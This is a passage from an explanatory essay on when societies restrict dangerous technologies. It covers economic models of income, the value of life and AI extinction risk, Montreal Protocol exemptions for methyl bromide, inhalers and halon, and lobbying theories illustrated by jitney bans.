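| 1 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
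| 10 | 0.19% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.018% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

The three formulas differ in how fast the value of extra consumption declines. Economists call this rate γ (gamma), and it is 2 in the first formula, 1 in the second and ½ in the third. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls to a quarter of its earlier level if γ is 2, to half if γ is 1, and to about 70% if γ is ½.

Jones concludes that if γ is 1 or more, society eventually becomes rich enough to stop doing dangerous research, but this could take a very long time. Consumption has to grow 1.8-fold under the first formula, and about 60-fold under the second, to halve the acceptable risk in the example. American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870.

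The Russian roulette model also leaves out research that makes life safer, so Jones built a fuller model in which scientists can work either on consumption goods or on things that save lives, such as drugs, airbags and pollution scrubbers. Safety research becomes less rewarding as safety improves, because fewer avoidable deaths remain, but more rewarding as incomes rise, because each life saved is worth more. If the effect of rising incomes is stronger, scientists move towards safety, and consumption grows more slowly than it could but never stops growing.

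The second effect is stronger if γ is greater than 1 + β, where β is the percentage fall in the death rate when health spending rises by 1%. American death rates fell by 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007 while health spending rose by 4.1% a year. Even if spending caused the whole improvement, β would be only about 0.3, so γ needs to be above roughly 1.3. Estimates of γ from financial markets and from how much people work are often above 1.5, but some estimates from how people spread their spending over time are below 1. In an earlier version of *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2011), a range of plausible values implied that consumption would grow in the long run at between 33% and 79% of the feasible rate.

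In the fuller model, a society that cares more about safety can pay to make a dangerous technology safer instead of giving it up.

### How the value of life changes with income

Jones's conclusion holds only if the value of life rises faster than income. Researchers test this by estimating an income elasticity, which is the percentage by which the value of a statistical life rises when income rises by 1%. Richer people will accept less risk for the same percentage gain in consumption if the elasticity is above 1, and more if it is below 1.

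Most comparisons between studies put the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life below 1, at least in rich countries. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2002) reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries of the extra money people receive for facing a risk of death, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 to 0.6. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) used surveys that ask people what they would pay for safety, and estimated about 0.55 for affluent countries and 1.0 for poorer ones.

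American regulators typically assume an income elasticity of 0.4 to 0.6. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, point out that figures in this range appear nonsensical for much poorer populations. In a hypothetical example, if the value per statistical life is $10 million for an American who earns $60,000, an elasticity of 0.5 makes it $1 million for someone who earns $600. This implies that the poorer person would be willing to spend $100, a sixth of a year's income, to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

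Studies that follow one population over time give a much higher figure. The economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated the value of life for American men aged 18 to 30 at ten-year intervals from 1940 to 1980. According to Jones, they and another team found that this value rose roughly twice as fast as income, consistent with a γ of about 2.

These studies address the question more directly, because they track a society as it gets richer instead of comparing rich and poor people. But more than incomes changed in those forty years. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* suggests that people may have become more averse to death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven, or may have changed their minds about how dangerous jobs like coal mining are. Trammell also doubts that the trend has to continue. New products give people more to spend money on, which could raise the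 value of extra consumption faster than the value of being alive. In that case, the value of a statistical life would fall.

Better data may not settle this soon. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Mortality Valuation In Policy Assessment* (2026) describes a new meta-analysis of 277 studies, covering 1970 to 2023, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Most of its estimates come from high-income and middle-income countries, and incomes vary too little among the rich ones to show a clear relationship between income and how much people value their safety. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) notes that researchers know much less about how people in poorer countries value their own safety.

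Even if the elasticity is only 0.5, richer people could still turn against particular technologies. Jones's condition compares a risk with a *percentage* gain in consumption, which makes sense for economic growth as a whole, but many technologies save people a roughly fixed amount of money. Suppose a cheap insulating material saves a household $500 but exposes one person to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The material is worth having if that person's value of a statistical life is $2 million, because the risk then costs $200, but not if it is $10 million, because the risk then costs $1,000. With any elasticity above zero, enough income growth will take a society from the lower value to the higher one. Income would have to grow fivefold with an elasticity of 1 and 25-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

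### Spending on health

In a 2013 research summary, also called *Life and Growth*, Jones reports that American health spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1960 to more than 17%, and that the share rose in every OECD country with data. He and Robert Hall had earlier calculated that it could be efficient for Americans to spend as much as 33% of GDP on health by 2050. Research also shifted toward health, which accounted for about 7% of American research and development in 1960 and about 25% in 2007. The share of patents for drugs and medical equipment rose from around 4% in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999.

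These trends fit the theory, but they have other possible causes. Medical care depends heavily on labour, so its price tends to rise relative to that of manufactured goods even if people want no more of it. In the southern United States, Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used changes in oil prices to isolate the effect of income and found that a 1% rise in local income raised hospital spending by only 0.7%. Jones replies that these income changes were temporary and local, so people may not have adjusted as they would to lasting growth. Health spending also includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads, so it is a rough measure of what people pay to stay alive.

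A society that spends more on medicine may be no stricter about dangerous machines. Health spending shows that people want to live longer, but it is only indirect evidence of what they will forbid.

### Is income the whole explanation?

In *The Rising Premium of Life*, a two-part series on the forum LessWrong, Linch (2025) argues that people value staying alive far more than their ancestors did, and that higher incomes explain only part of the change. Since 1950, American health spending per person has grown about 13.5-fold after inflation, while incomes have grown about fourfold. Linch sees the same shift in behaviour that costs no money, such as keeping children close to home or staying in before governments ordered COVID lockdowns. Linch estimates that income explains most of the rise in spending on health and safety, but only 10 to 40% of the change in this other behaviour.

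The point about free behaviour is weaker than it looks, because in Jones's model people whose lives are worth more to them should avoid all sorts of dangers, including ones they could avoid without spending money. A better argument is that rich children in 1970 had more freedom to roam than poor children have today. If that is true, family income can't be the main reason, but Linch gives no data for it.

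The series goes through several rival explanations:

- Fear of lawsuits may have made schools and companies more cautious. Linch credits this with 15 to 30% of the change in organisations, but it doesn't explain why parents keep children indoors.
- Anxious elites may have imposed their preferences on everyone else. Linch gives this a 5% chance of being the main cause, partly because elites in very different countries would have had to change at the same time.
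- Earlier generations may have valued life just as much but had no antibiotics or seat belts to buy.
- People may simply hear more about dangers. Linch objects that much of the resulting caution really does save lives, which is hard to explain if people are only reacting to frightening news.
- People may have become more averse to risk of every kind, including risks with money and careers. Linch considers this the strongest rival and gives it a 35% chance.

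These percentages are Linch's guesses, and Linch acknowledges weaknesses in the case. The estimates of the value of life depend on a few wage studies, mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s, and health spending reflects prices as well as the amount of care. American deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol rose during a period when people supposedly valued life more than ever. Rich people also spend surprisingly little on research into ageing. Linch used the AI model Claude to generate some of the evidence and does not vouch for the exact figures.

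If Linch is right, a society could become less tolerant of dangerous technology without becoming richer, and a country that grew rich quickly might stay tolerant of it for a while. The historical evidence can't yet separate the effect of income from the effect of changing attitudes, because incomes, medicine, lawsuits and secular beliefs all changed over the same decades.

### Growth and the risk of extinction from AI

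In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses the same reasoning to ask how much risk of human extinction the benefits of AI would justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1% figure. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the yearly gain is ten times the yearly risk.

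The multiple is about six today, and the answer depends on how quickly it rises. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years to reach the limit of ten. By then consumption is 55 times today's level, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop using the AI after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls to five. The United States has already passed that, so it should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is.

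In Jones's second model, people accept a one-off risk of extinction from AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case he calls a singularity. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

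| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. With γ at 2 and a year of life worth six times a year's consumption, the utility of a year is 6 now and can never exceed 7. Going from 6 to 7 at once would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually deliver much of that gain anyway. After Jones discounts the future, the gain from ordinary growth is worth half as much as getting the whole gain immediately, which halves the acceptable risk.

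The value of a longer life has no such ceiling, because an extra year is worth as much as the years before it. With Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate gives people a third more years of life, which by itself justifies a 25% risk of losing everything. So as people grow richer, they should get stricter about AI that only makes goods cheaper, but they might still take large risks for AI that cures diseases.

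Giving more weight to the future sharpens this contrast. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, because people are risking a future they value more. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because many future generations would also live longer.

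Few people would accept a nine in ten chance of extinction on those terms, which suggests that the model leaves out something they care about. One possible omission, which Jones himself points out, is that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's risk is the same. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, and including that view in the model would lower the level of acceptable risk.

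Both models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's work to include a pause. An error in the code could make it miss the best length of pause. Houlden published a correction in August 2025, and found some pause worthwhile in certain cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier adapted *Life and Growth* to a world where risk grows with consumption but people can spend money to reduce it. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to be in great danger but not yet rich enough to spend enough on safety. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists his newer paper on how much to spend on reducing the risk from AI.

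### Optimal choice and actual politics

These models describe what a single well-informed planner would choose for everyone. Jones warns that real economies have taxes, institutions and imperfections that his planner does not face, and he leaves open whether markets would reach the same result.

The benefits and risks of a disputed technology often go to different people, as they did with hydraulic mining in California. Rising wealth helped end the mining by strengthening the farmers who opposed it, which differs from a whole society deciding it can afford more safety.

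People within a society also differ in how much risk they should accept. Jones notes that people in the poorest countries, and poorer Americans, have more to gain from higher consumption than the rich do, and so would be more willing to accept risk from AI. If he is right, an average value of life can't determine how much risk a society should accept, because someone still has to decide whose preferences count.

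The models also explain little about timing, because they compare a gain with a risk as if nobody had yet built anything. A legislature that wants to withdraw permission for an existing technology has to deal with firms that have invested in it and workers who depend on it, so a country may keep using a technology that it would reject if someone proposed it today. Restrictions could come decades after the country's income has passed the point where the risk stops being worthwhile.

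Governments can also give safety more or less weight while incomes stay the same. Most American federal agencies have valued each death avoided at about $10 million, and according to The Journalist's Resource, such estimates helped justify many safety standards over the past half century. Agencies once used much lower figures, which the economist Kip Viscusi campaigned to raise in the early 1980s. A Fortune opinion article (2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency, which had used a value of about $11.7 million, had stopped counting the benefits of lives saved when evaluating air pollution rules.

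## Does restriction wait until a substitute exists?

Jones's models weigh a technology's risk against its whole benefit, but where a good substitute exists, a society that bans the technology loses only the difference in benefit between the two. Societies might therefore restrict a dangerous technology once a substitute arrives, whatever has happened to incomes. Chemicals that damage the ozone layer are a good test, because governments made the lack of a substitute a legal condition for using them and then recorded who still claimed to have none.

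### The essential-use test

Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. By 1992 they were setting dates to end production altogether, and they knew that some users would not be ready. The rule they agreed for those users, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, counts a use as essential only if it is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if it has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

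A use can therefore lose its status because a substitute appears, but the right to copy semaglutide ended because supply of the drug itself recovered.

A user seeking an exemption must go through a government, which nominates the use at least nine months before the treaty members' annual meeting, or six months for halons, a group of chemicals used to put out fires. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a body of outside experts, then recommends how much of the chemical to allow, for how long, and how to bring alternatives to market as soon as possible. The members make the final decision. The rule sets no maximum length for an exemption, but the panel must keep checking which uses should no longer qualify.

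Even for an essential use, the 1992 rule bars new production of the chemical if existing stocks are large and pure enough, and it requires users to take every economically feasible step to reduce their use and emissions. It does not require them to pay for research into a substitute.

That omission matters because an exemption can discourage the research that would end it. Suppose a company could develop a substitute for $100 million. It would earn $300 million if governments banned the old chemical, but nothing if they kept exempting the old chemical, because it is cheaper. Ignoring interest, the investment is worthwhile only if the chance of a ban is above one in three. If governments have renewed the exemption every time, the company may reasonably estimate a lower chance and not invest. Users can then truthfully report that there is no substitute, and governments renew the exemption again.

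A ban that companies expect to be enforced should encourage the supply of substitutes. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) gives an example from insulating foam, which manufacturers make by adding a gas that forms bubbles. Producers of the newer, less harmful gases have expanded their capacity to meet the demand they expect from stricter rules. In that industry, the restriction came first and helped to create the supply of substitutes.

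### Methyl bromide after the ban

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds, fungi and worms. Growers inject it about two feet into the soil before planting and cover the ground with plastic, but between 50% and 95% of it still escapes into the air. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that rich countries would cut production and imports in stages and stop them by 2005.

They also created an exemption for "critical" uses, which was easier to get than the one for essential uses. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, applicants had to show that there was no feasible alternative and that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption". A strawberry grower could argue that the strawberry market would suffer, even though society would keep functioning without strawberries. In return, rich countries had to show that they had research programmes to develop alternatives.

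The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measured American requests for methyl bromide against 1991 consumption of about 25,500 tonnes. The figures below come from EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* (2008) and from its record of methyl bromide left over from before 2005.

| Year | US request, % of 1991 level | Authorised, % of 1991 level | Old US stock at year's end, tonnes |
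|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 9,974 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 7,941 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 6,458 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 4,271 |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 3,064 |
| 2010 | 15.7 | not yet decided | 1,803 |

In 2003 and 2004, the United States could produce and import methyl bromide at up to 30% of its 1991 level. In 2005, the first year of the supposed ban, it could use 37%, some of it from stocks. The ban therefore changed little at first for American growers as a group.

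After that the requests fell every year, which EPA attributed partly to new alternatives reaching the market. Golf courses, tobacco, ginger and pistachios dropped off EPA's *List of Critical Uses*. By 2016 only Californian strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork still had exemptions, and the requests for crops then ended. The last critical-use exemption anywhere let Canada use 2.85 tonnes on strawberry runners (the young plants that growers set out in fields) in 2025, twenty years after the date of the ban (UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*). No country asked for an exemption in 2026.

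### Why other countries stopped sooner

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that campaigned against the exemptions, says in *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* that the Bush administration was catering to a few chemical companies and a small farm lobby, while growers in Europe and Australia quickly gave up the chemical. The group says the United States received about 90% of all exemptions each year.

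The treaty's records are more mixed. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2005) lists the first exemptions agreed for 2007, and the American share is indeed 90%. But the Secretariat's *Critical use exemptions* (2004) gives the United States less than 60% of the production allowed for 2006. In 2006 Italy could produce or import 1,746 tonnes, much of it for tomatoes and strawberries, and Spain 941 tonnes, about half of it for strawberry fruit. So southern European growers also told their governments that they had no feasible alternative, and their governments agreed.

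The EU stopped requesting exemptions for methyl bromide after 2008, while the United States kept requesting them for some of the same crops for eight more years. Soils, pests and pesticide laws vary, so a method that works in Spain might fail in Florida or be illegal there. Steam, for example, replaces methyl bromide only for certain pests and soil types. But tomatoes, strawberries and peppers made up more than two thirds of the American uses approved for 2007, and European growers were learning to manage without the chemical on all three. So the existence of a substitute alone probably did not determine when each stopped. The term "economically feasible" leaves governments a lot of room to decide how much extra cost their growers should bear.

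The stock of old methyl bromide further weakened the American case, because the treaty allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient. NRDC found government data showing that three companies held huge stocks, and argued that these could meet growers' needs without new production. EPA's figures support this for 2005 and part of 2006. The stock was 12,994 tonnes at the end of 2004, and the critical uses authorised for 2005 came to about 9,400 tonnes. If the owners had sold it to the growers who needed it, the stock could have covered all of those uses and more than 40% of the uses authorised for 2006. After that, growers would have needed new production or an alternative.

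Instead, the treaty's members let the United States combine new supply with existing stocks. For 2007 they approved uses of 6,749 tonnes but only 5,149 tonnes of new supply, so about 1,600 tonnes had to come from stocks. The stock fell by almost that much during the year, and it lasted until about 2014. The stock made the ban easier on growers, but it also prevented a shortage that would have made finding alternatives urgent.

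### The exemption for quarantine

Methyl bromide is an unusually good test of whether open-ended exemptions discourage substitutes, because one of its uses never had to pass an annual review. Exporters and port authorities fumigate logs, fruit and other goods with it to stop pests crossing borders. The treaty exempts this quarantine and pre-shipment treatment from its controls, with no end date or limit on quantity.

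Critical uses of methyl bromide fell to zero, while exempt uses still amounted to about 8,000 tonnes in 2024. That was about a fifth less than a few years earlier, but the amount in the atmosphere, which had been dropping, has levelled off since 2019. For pre-shipment treatment, TEAP considers several alternatives safer than methyl bromide and at least as effective. It is less optimistic about quarantine, where many countries may need the chemical for particular pests for a long time.

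An open-ended exemption also attracts uses that are no longer allowed elsewhere. Only the United States classes the fumigation of nursery soil as quarantine. Other countries treated it as an ordinary controlled use and phased it out. In 2009 TEAP estimated the American use at up to 1,476 tonnes, equal to about a third of all the critical uses authorised for the country that year. The amount seems to have fallen since, but the panel has no accurate figures.

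The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because exporters can't always choose their treatment. India, for instance, has required logs from Uruguay to be fumigated with methyl bromide before shipping. A pest that gets through can also do far more damage than a poor strawberry harvest. Some of the continued use may therefore be due to a lack of substitutes rather than a lack of pressure to adopt them.

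New Zealand's experience suggests that pressure still matters. Its quarantine use of methyl bromide fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 6 tonnes in 2022. Fumigators adopted equipment to recapture the gas, which made it more expensive to use. Stripping the bark off logs was not a new method, but it became competitive only when the cost of using methyl bromide rose. Fumigators also switched to another gas, phosphine, for timber in ships' holds. Some of the reduction may be misleading, since New Zealand has negotiated to have logs treated on arrival in India instead.

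A drop in supply may now restrict use where the treaty has not. The only American producer plans to stop at the end of 2026, and India and the United States together account for more than three quarters of world production.

### Inhalers

Asthma inhalers followed the course that the essential-use test was meant to produce. Many used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to push the drug into the lungs. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for most purposes at the start of 1996, but inhalers kept an exemption because patients could not safely go without them.

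Drug companies developed inhalers that used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone, to replace those that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The first reached American patients in 1996. Before the FDA would ban the CFC versions, its rules required enough supply of the new product, experience of its use and evidence that it served patients adequately. For albuterol, the most common drug for relieving asthma attacks, the agency ended sales of CFC inhalers at the end of 2008, twelve years after the first substitute arrived.

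The companies had good reason to invest, because they knew that governments meant to end the exemption. The new inhalers also came with new patents, so a ban on CFCs would remove cheap generic competitors. As a result, American patients paid higher prices.

HFCs have since become a problem themselves because they are powerful greenhouse gases. At least ten companies are developing inhalers with less harmful propellants, and one has launched the first in the United Kingdom. The treaty requires countries to reduce HFCs in stages but, unlike CFCs, not to stop using them altogether. At a meeting in July 2026, one delegate wanted to keep this approach because some patients can't tolerate the alternatives. Another pointed out that this type of inhaler delivers about 70% of all inhaled doses worldwide, so a disruption would affect many people. Both remarks appear in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's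 *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

### Halon 1301 in aircraft

Halon 1301 puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. Rich countries stopped producing halons for general use in 1994, but the Montreal Protocol controls production and trade, not use. Airlines can therefore keep using recycled halon without applying for an essential-use exemption. The treaty sets no end date for this use, although the stock of halon can run out.

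That stock is shrinking faster than earlier estimates implied. In 2015 experts expected the available supply to run out between 2036 and 2056. TEAP's latest range is 2031 to 2039. When an aircraft's extinguishers leak or go off, the operator refills them from the available stock, so the stock falls quickly while the amount of halon inside equipment stays roughly constant. Some owners have also destroyed halon to earn carbon credits. According to slides from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (2026), the amount installed in aircraft is still growing, and designs now in production will need halon for at least another 50 years.

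The one serious candidate to replace it in cargo holds is a blend of carbon dioxide and 2-BTP. At the July 2026 meeting, a TEAP expert said the aviation industry was unwilling to pay to fully develop the blend while it might be banned. The ban could come from the EU's proposed restriction on PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals that includes 2-BTP under the proposal's definition. In March 2026 an EU committee recommended a 12-year exemption for 2-BTP in hand-held extinguishers on aircraft, but none for the blend in cargo holds.

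The PFAS proposal is a reasonable excuse for delay now, but it can't explain the whole delay, because it began in 2021, more than 25 years after halon production ended. A replacement must meet severe technical demands, since it has to pass aviation's own fire tests and then go through certification. But recycled halon met those demands throughout, so manufacturers had little to gain from an expensive alternative.

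Deadlines for replacing halon have also been easy to move. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had planned to require a replacement in the cargo holds of aircraft designs submitted for approval after about 2024. In 2025 its assembly asked for a proposed new date and encouraged governments to consider an essential-use nomination, which could allow new halon production. A manufacturer would have lost money by investing in an alternative to meet the 2024 deadline.

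One delegate at the July meeting, apparently speaking for the EU, was more hopeful. She said her group had approved the blend for several uses, had prohibited new halon systems in cargo holds from the end of 2024, and would require operators to replace existing ones by the end of 2040. It would also consider aviation when writing exemptions to the PFAS rules. TEAP still describes engines and cargo holds as reliant on halon 1301. Both accounts can be true, since regulators can approve a chemical years before anyone certifies and installs a working system that uses it.

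If the halon runs out, the essential-use procedure may be hard to apply. Each government has to nominate a quantity for its own country, but aircraft cross borders and may need their halon refilled anywhere, so no government can predict how much it will need. Several delegates saw no hurry to fix this because they did not expect a shortage soon.

### The EU's essential-use criteria

The European Commission has tried to extend the test from ozone-depleting chemicals to what it calls the most harmful substances, including those that cause cancer, damage fertility, disrupt hormones, or persist and build up in living things. The two conditions in its *Guiding criteria and principles for the essential use concept* (2024) are essentially those of the Montreal Protocol.

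The Commission assesses whether each use of a chemical or product is essential in its context, not whether the chemical or product is essential in general. A substance might be essential in a lamp for hospital surgery but not in a lamp at home, or necessary for safety in an aircraft engine but purely decorative in the same aircraft's carpet. This test is harder to evade than a general exemption for hospitals or aviation, but it requires regulators to make far more decisions.

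The criteria also address the danger that exemptions will discourage substitutes. The Commission considers a time limit followed by a review useful in most cases, and suggests that regulators could require users to submit plans for switching to an alternative. It acknowledges that companies need enough time to recover their investments. The definition of an acceptable alternative is potentially stricter than the Montreal Protocol's, because the alternative must be safer and perform well enough for society. Cost is considered only where a particular law includes it, though most EU chemical laws do.

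None of this binds anyone until legislators write it into a specific law. REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, was the obvious place to do this, and in 2020 the Commission had promised to revise it. After repeated delays, an internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, announced that the revision would not go ahead, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, describes a chemical industry struggling with energy costs and foreign competition and asking for stable rules. The Commission now plans smaller technical changes and better enforcement during its current term.

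The EU can still restrict chemicals under existing law, and it adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and July 2026. The committee that weighs the economic effects of the proposed PFAS restriction adopted a final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. In *Europe's PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*, White & Case expects the EU to adopt the restriction in 2027. Without a general essential-use rule in REACH, officials will have to decide the length and conditions of each PFAS exemption separately, including any for the chemical that might replace halon.

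## Who campaigns to end a permission?

A permission with no expiry date lasts until somebody persuades a government or a court to end it, even if the need for it has passed. Campaigners usually have their own interests at stake. Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly wanted to win customers back from compounding pharmacies, and California's farmers wanted miners to stop burying their land. Use of a technology can therefore continue for decades after the need has gone if nobody influential loses from it, while influential people who do lose from it may get it restricted when others still need it.

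### Why people campaign for restrictions

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member gets a bigger share of whatever the group wins. If a rule would earn one company $1 million and cost a million people $2 each, the company will pay for a lobbyist, but hardly anyone will go to a meeting to save $2. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson added that such groups form slowly and rarely disband, so a society that stays stable for generations accumulates them, and they slow its adoption of new techniques. On this account, a restriction comes quickly if the people who lose from a technology are few and already organised, but it may come long after the need has ended, or never, if they are many and scattered.

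Bruce Yandle, another economist, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that rules last when both moral campaigners and people who profit from the rules support them. The title refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. Moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the firms that profit keep defending the rule after the campaigners have moved on. The makers of the new asthma inhalers were bootleggers in this sense, because the ban on CFCs removed their generic competitors. If Yandle is right, a moral campaign may achieve little for years and then succeed once some firm can profit from it.

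The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1997) argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that people who resist a new technique are usually defending themselves against a loss they expect, rather than acting from ignorance or fear of machines. They may lose their jobs, the value of their equipment, decent working conditions or the use of skills that took years to learn. Owners of equipment have seldom fought for long, because they can buy the new kind. Lancashire mill owners who had relied on water power, for example, bought steam engines. A middle-aged weaver can't learn a new trade so easily, and dockers and drivers who oppose automation today are in much the same position.

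People who expect to lose also have a reason to take the decision away from the market. A customer can vote for a technique by buying it, but someone who dislikes it can only decline to buy, which has no more effect than indifference. Mokyr writes a society's decision as

G = a × GM + b × GD + (1 − a − b) × GV

GM is what the market would decide, GD is what an authorised body such as a council or court would decide, and GV is the result of a popular vote. The weights a and b are the shares of decisions that the market and the authorised body make. If a is 1, only buyers and sellers decide. People who lose out because of the technology therefore try to reduce a, for example by arguing that the technology needs a licence, and then try to persuade whoever decides instead. On this account, they start campaigning when they start losing out, whether or not the need for the technology has ended.

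Once a technique has been permitted for years, some people's income depends on it, and they have as much reason to defend it as the people it harms have to oppose it.

### Jitneys

On 1 July 1914, after checking that city ordinances allowed it, a Los Angeles man named Draper began carrying passengers in his car for five cents. *Overview of Jitney Operations in Los Angeles* (1983) treats this as the birth of the jitney, named after a slang word for five cents. According to Saltzman and Solomon's *Jitney Operations in the United States*, similar services had run between some western cities since about 1910. They spread widely when a recession put men who had recently bought cars out of work. Regulators at first ignored jitneys. Passengers liked them because they came often, they changed their routes to suit demand and nobody had to stand.

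Kansas City went from no jitneys to 200 in two weeks, according to the technology site Gizmodo. They carried nearly 25,000 passengers a day, and almost twice as many two weeks later. The Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney's Fate?* (2015) reports more than 62,000 jitneys in 175 cities within a year of the start in Los Angeles. A trade magazine, The Motor Bus, estimated only 24,000 by 1916, but it used the crude method of doubling its number of subscribers to account for drivers who did not subscribe. Both figures could still be roughly right, because cities had begun to restrict jitneys in the meantime.

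In Paterson, Bridgeport and Detroit, jitneys took up to half of the streetcars' rush-hour passengers on the routes where they competed. The Saturday Evening Post reported that the Los Angeles streetcar company might have been losing thousands of dollars a day, which is plausible. Even after hundreds of jitney drivers had given up, 800 were still working there. If each carried 125 passengers a day, the early Kansas City rate, they would have collected about $5,000 a day in five-cent fares. Some of those passengers would probably have walked otherwise, so not all of that money would have gone to the streetcars.

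The streetcar companies also had a reasonable complaint about fairness. In some places they had to help pay for street lighting and paving, as the economics site Econlib notes. Their trade paper called the jitney "a malignant growth" and "this Frankenstein of transportation", according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank.

The companies led the campaign against jitneys, and taxi firms, property associations, civic groups and safety societies joined it. The safety campaigners had good reason to worry. Many drivers were inexperienced, and some built enormous contraptions onto the backs of their cars. Drivers often forgot to include wear in their costs, so they wore out their Fords and had no money to replace them. A driver whose only asset was a worn-out Ford could not pay much to a pedestrian he had injured, which is a good argument for compulsory insurance.

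Almost every city passed an ordinance against jitneys. Many required a large bond to cover accidents. A draft before Oakland's city council would have set the bond at $10,000 per driver, at a time when drivers in Los Angeles probably made no more than $3 a day. Drivers would have paid only a fraction of the bond as a premium, but many had little to spare. Other ordinances required a franchise for a fixed route. The authorities granted one if they thought "public convenience and necessity" called for it, and did not consider the driver's own need for work.

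Jitney owners in Los Angeles accepted many of the city's proposed rules but objected to the licence fee, compulsory insurance and having to carry passengers of every race. The mayor vetoed one ordinance for being too weak, and after a few years the city outlawed jitneys because its railways were losing revenue. By 1919 the streetcar companies had won in most of the country.

A fading need doesn't explain well why cities restricted jitneys. Passengers were still choosing them at the time, and if the drivers had all found better jobs, jitneys would have disappeared without any ordinance. Many drivers returned when unemployment rose in the 1930s. Los Angeles voters only narrowly rejected a proposal to hand all public transport to individually owned jitneys.

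Olson's account explains why the rules came so quickly. The streetcar companies were large, organised and used to dealing with city governments before the first jitney appeared, while each jitney passenger had little at stake and drivers came and went. Yandle's account also fits, since safety societies and streetcar companies wanted the same rules. Saltzman and Solomon found many of those rules still in force decades later.

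Mokyr is right that the campaign began with the losses, but his point about owners of equipment needs a qualification. The streetcar companies could have bought motor buses, as London's main omnibus company had done, replacing its horse-drawn vehicles with more than 3,000 of them by 1914. But the American companies had invested vast sums in streetcar lines, so they fought the jitneys instead. The ordinances let them switch at their own pace, and once most of the jitneys had gone, they went from 370 buses in 1922 to 8,277 in 1927.

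In Jersey City, Mayor Frank Hague was powerful enough to stop Public Service from getting such ordinances passed or enforced. Jitneys multiplied there and eventually became small bus companies. People in Jersey City probably didn't need jitneys much more than people elsewhere in New Jersey did, so the mayor's power better explains the difference.

### The short-handled hoe

For about sixty years, California growers had farmworkers thin lettuce and weed sugar beet with a hoe roughly twelve inches long, which forced them to bend double for most of the day. Workers called it *el cortito*, "the short one". Growers said they needed it because a long hoe was too clumsy for delicate crops. In *I can no longer bend over*, a farmworker named Jesus Serrano said growers liked the short hoe because it let them see who was resting.

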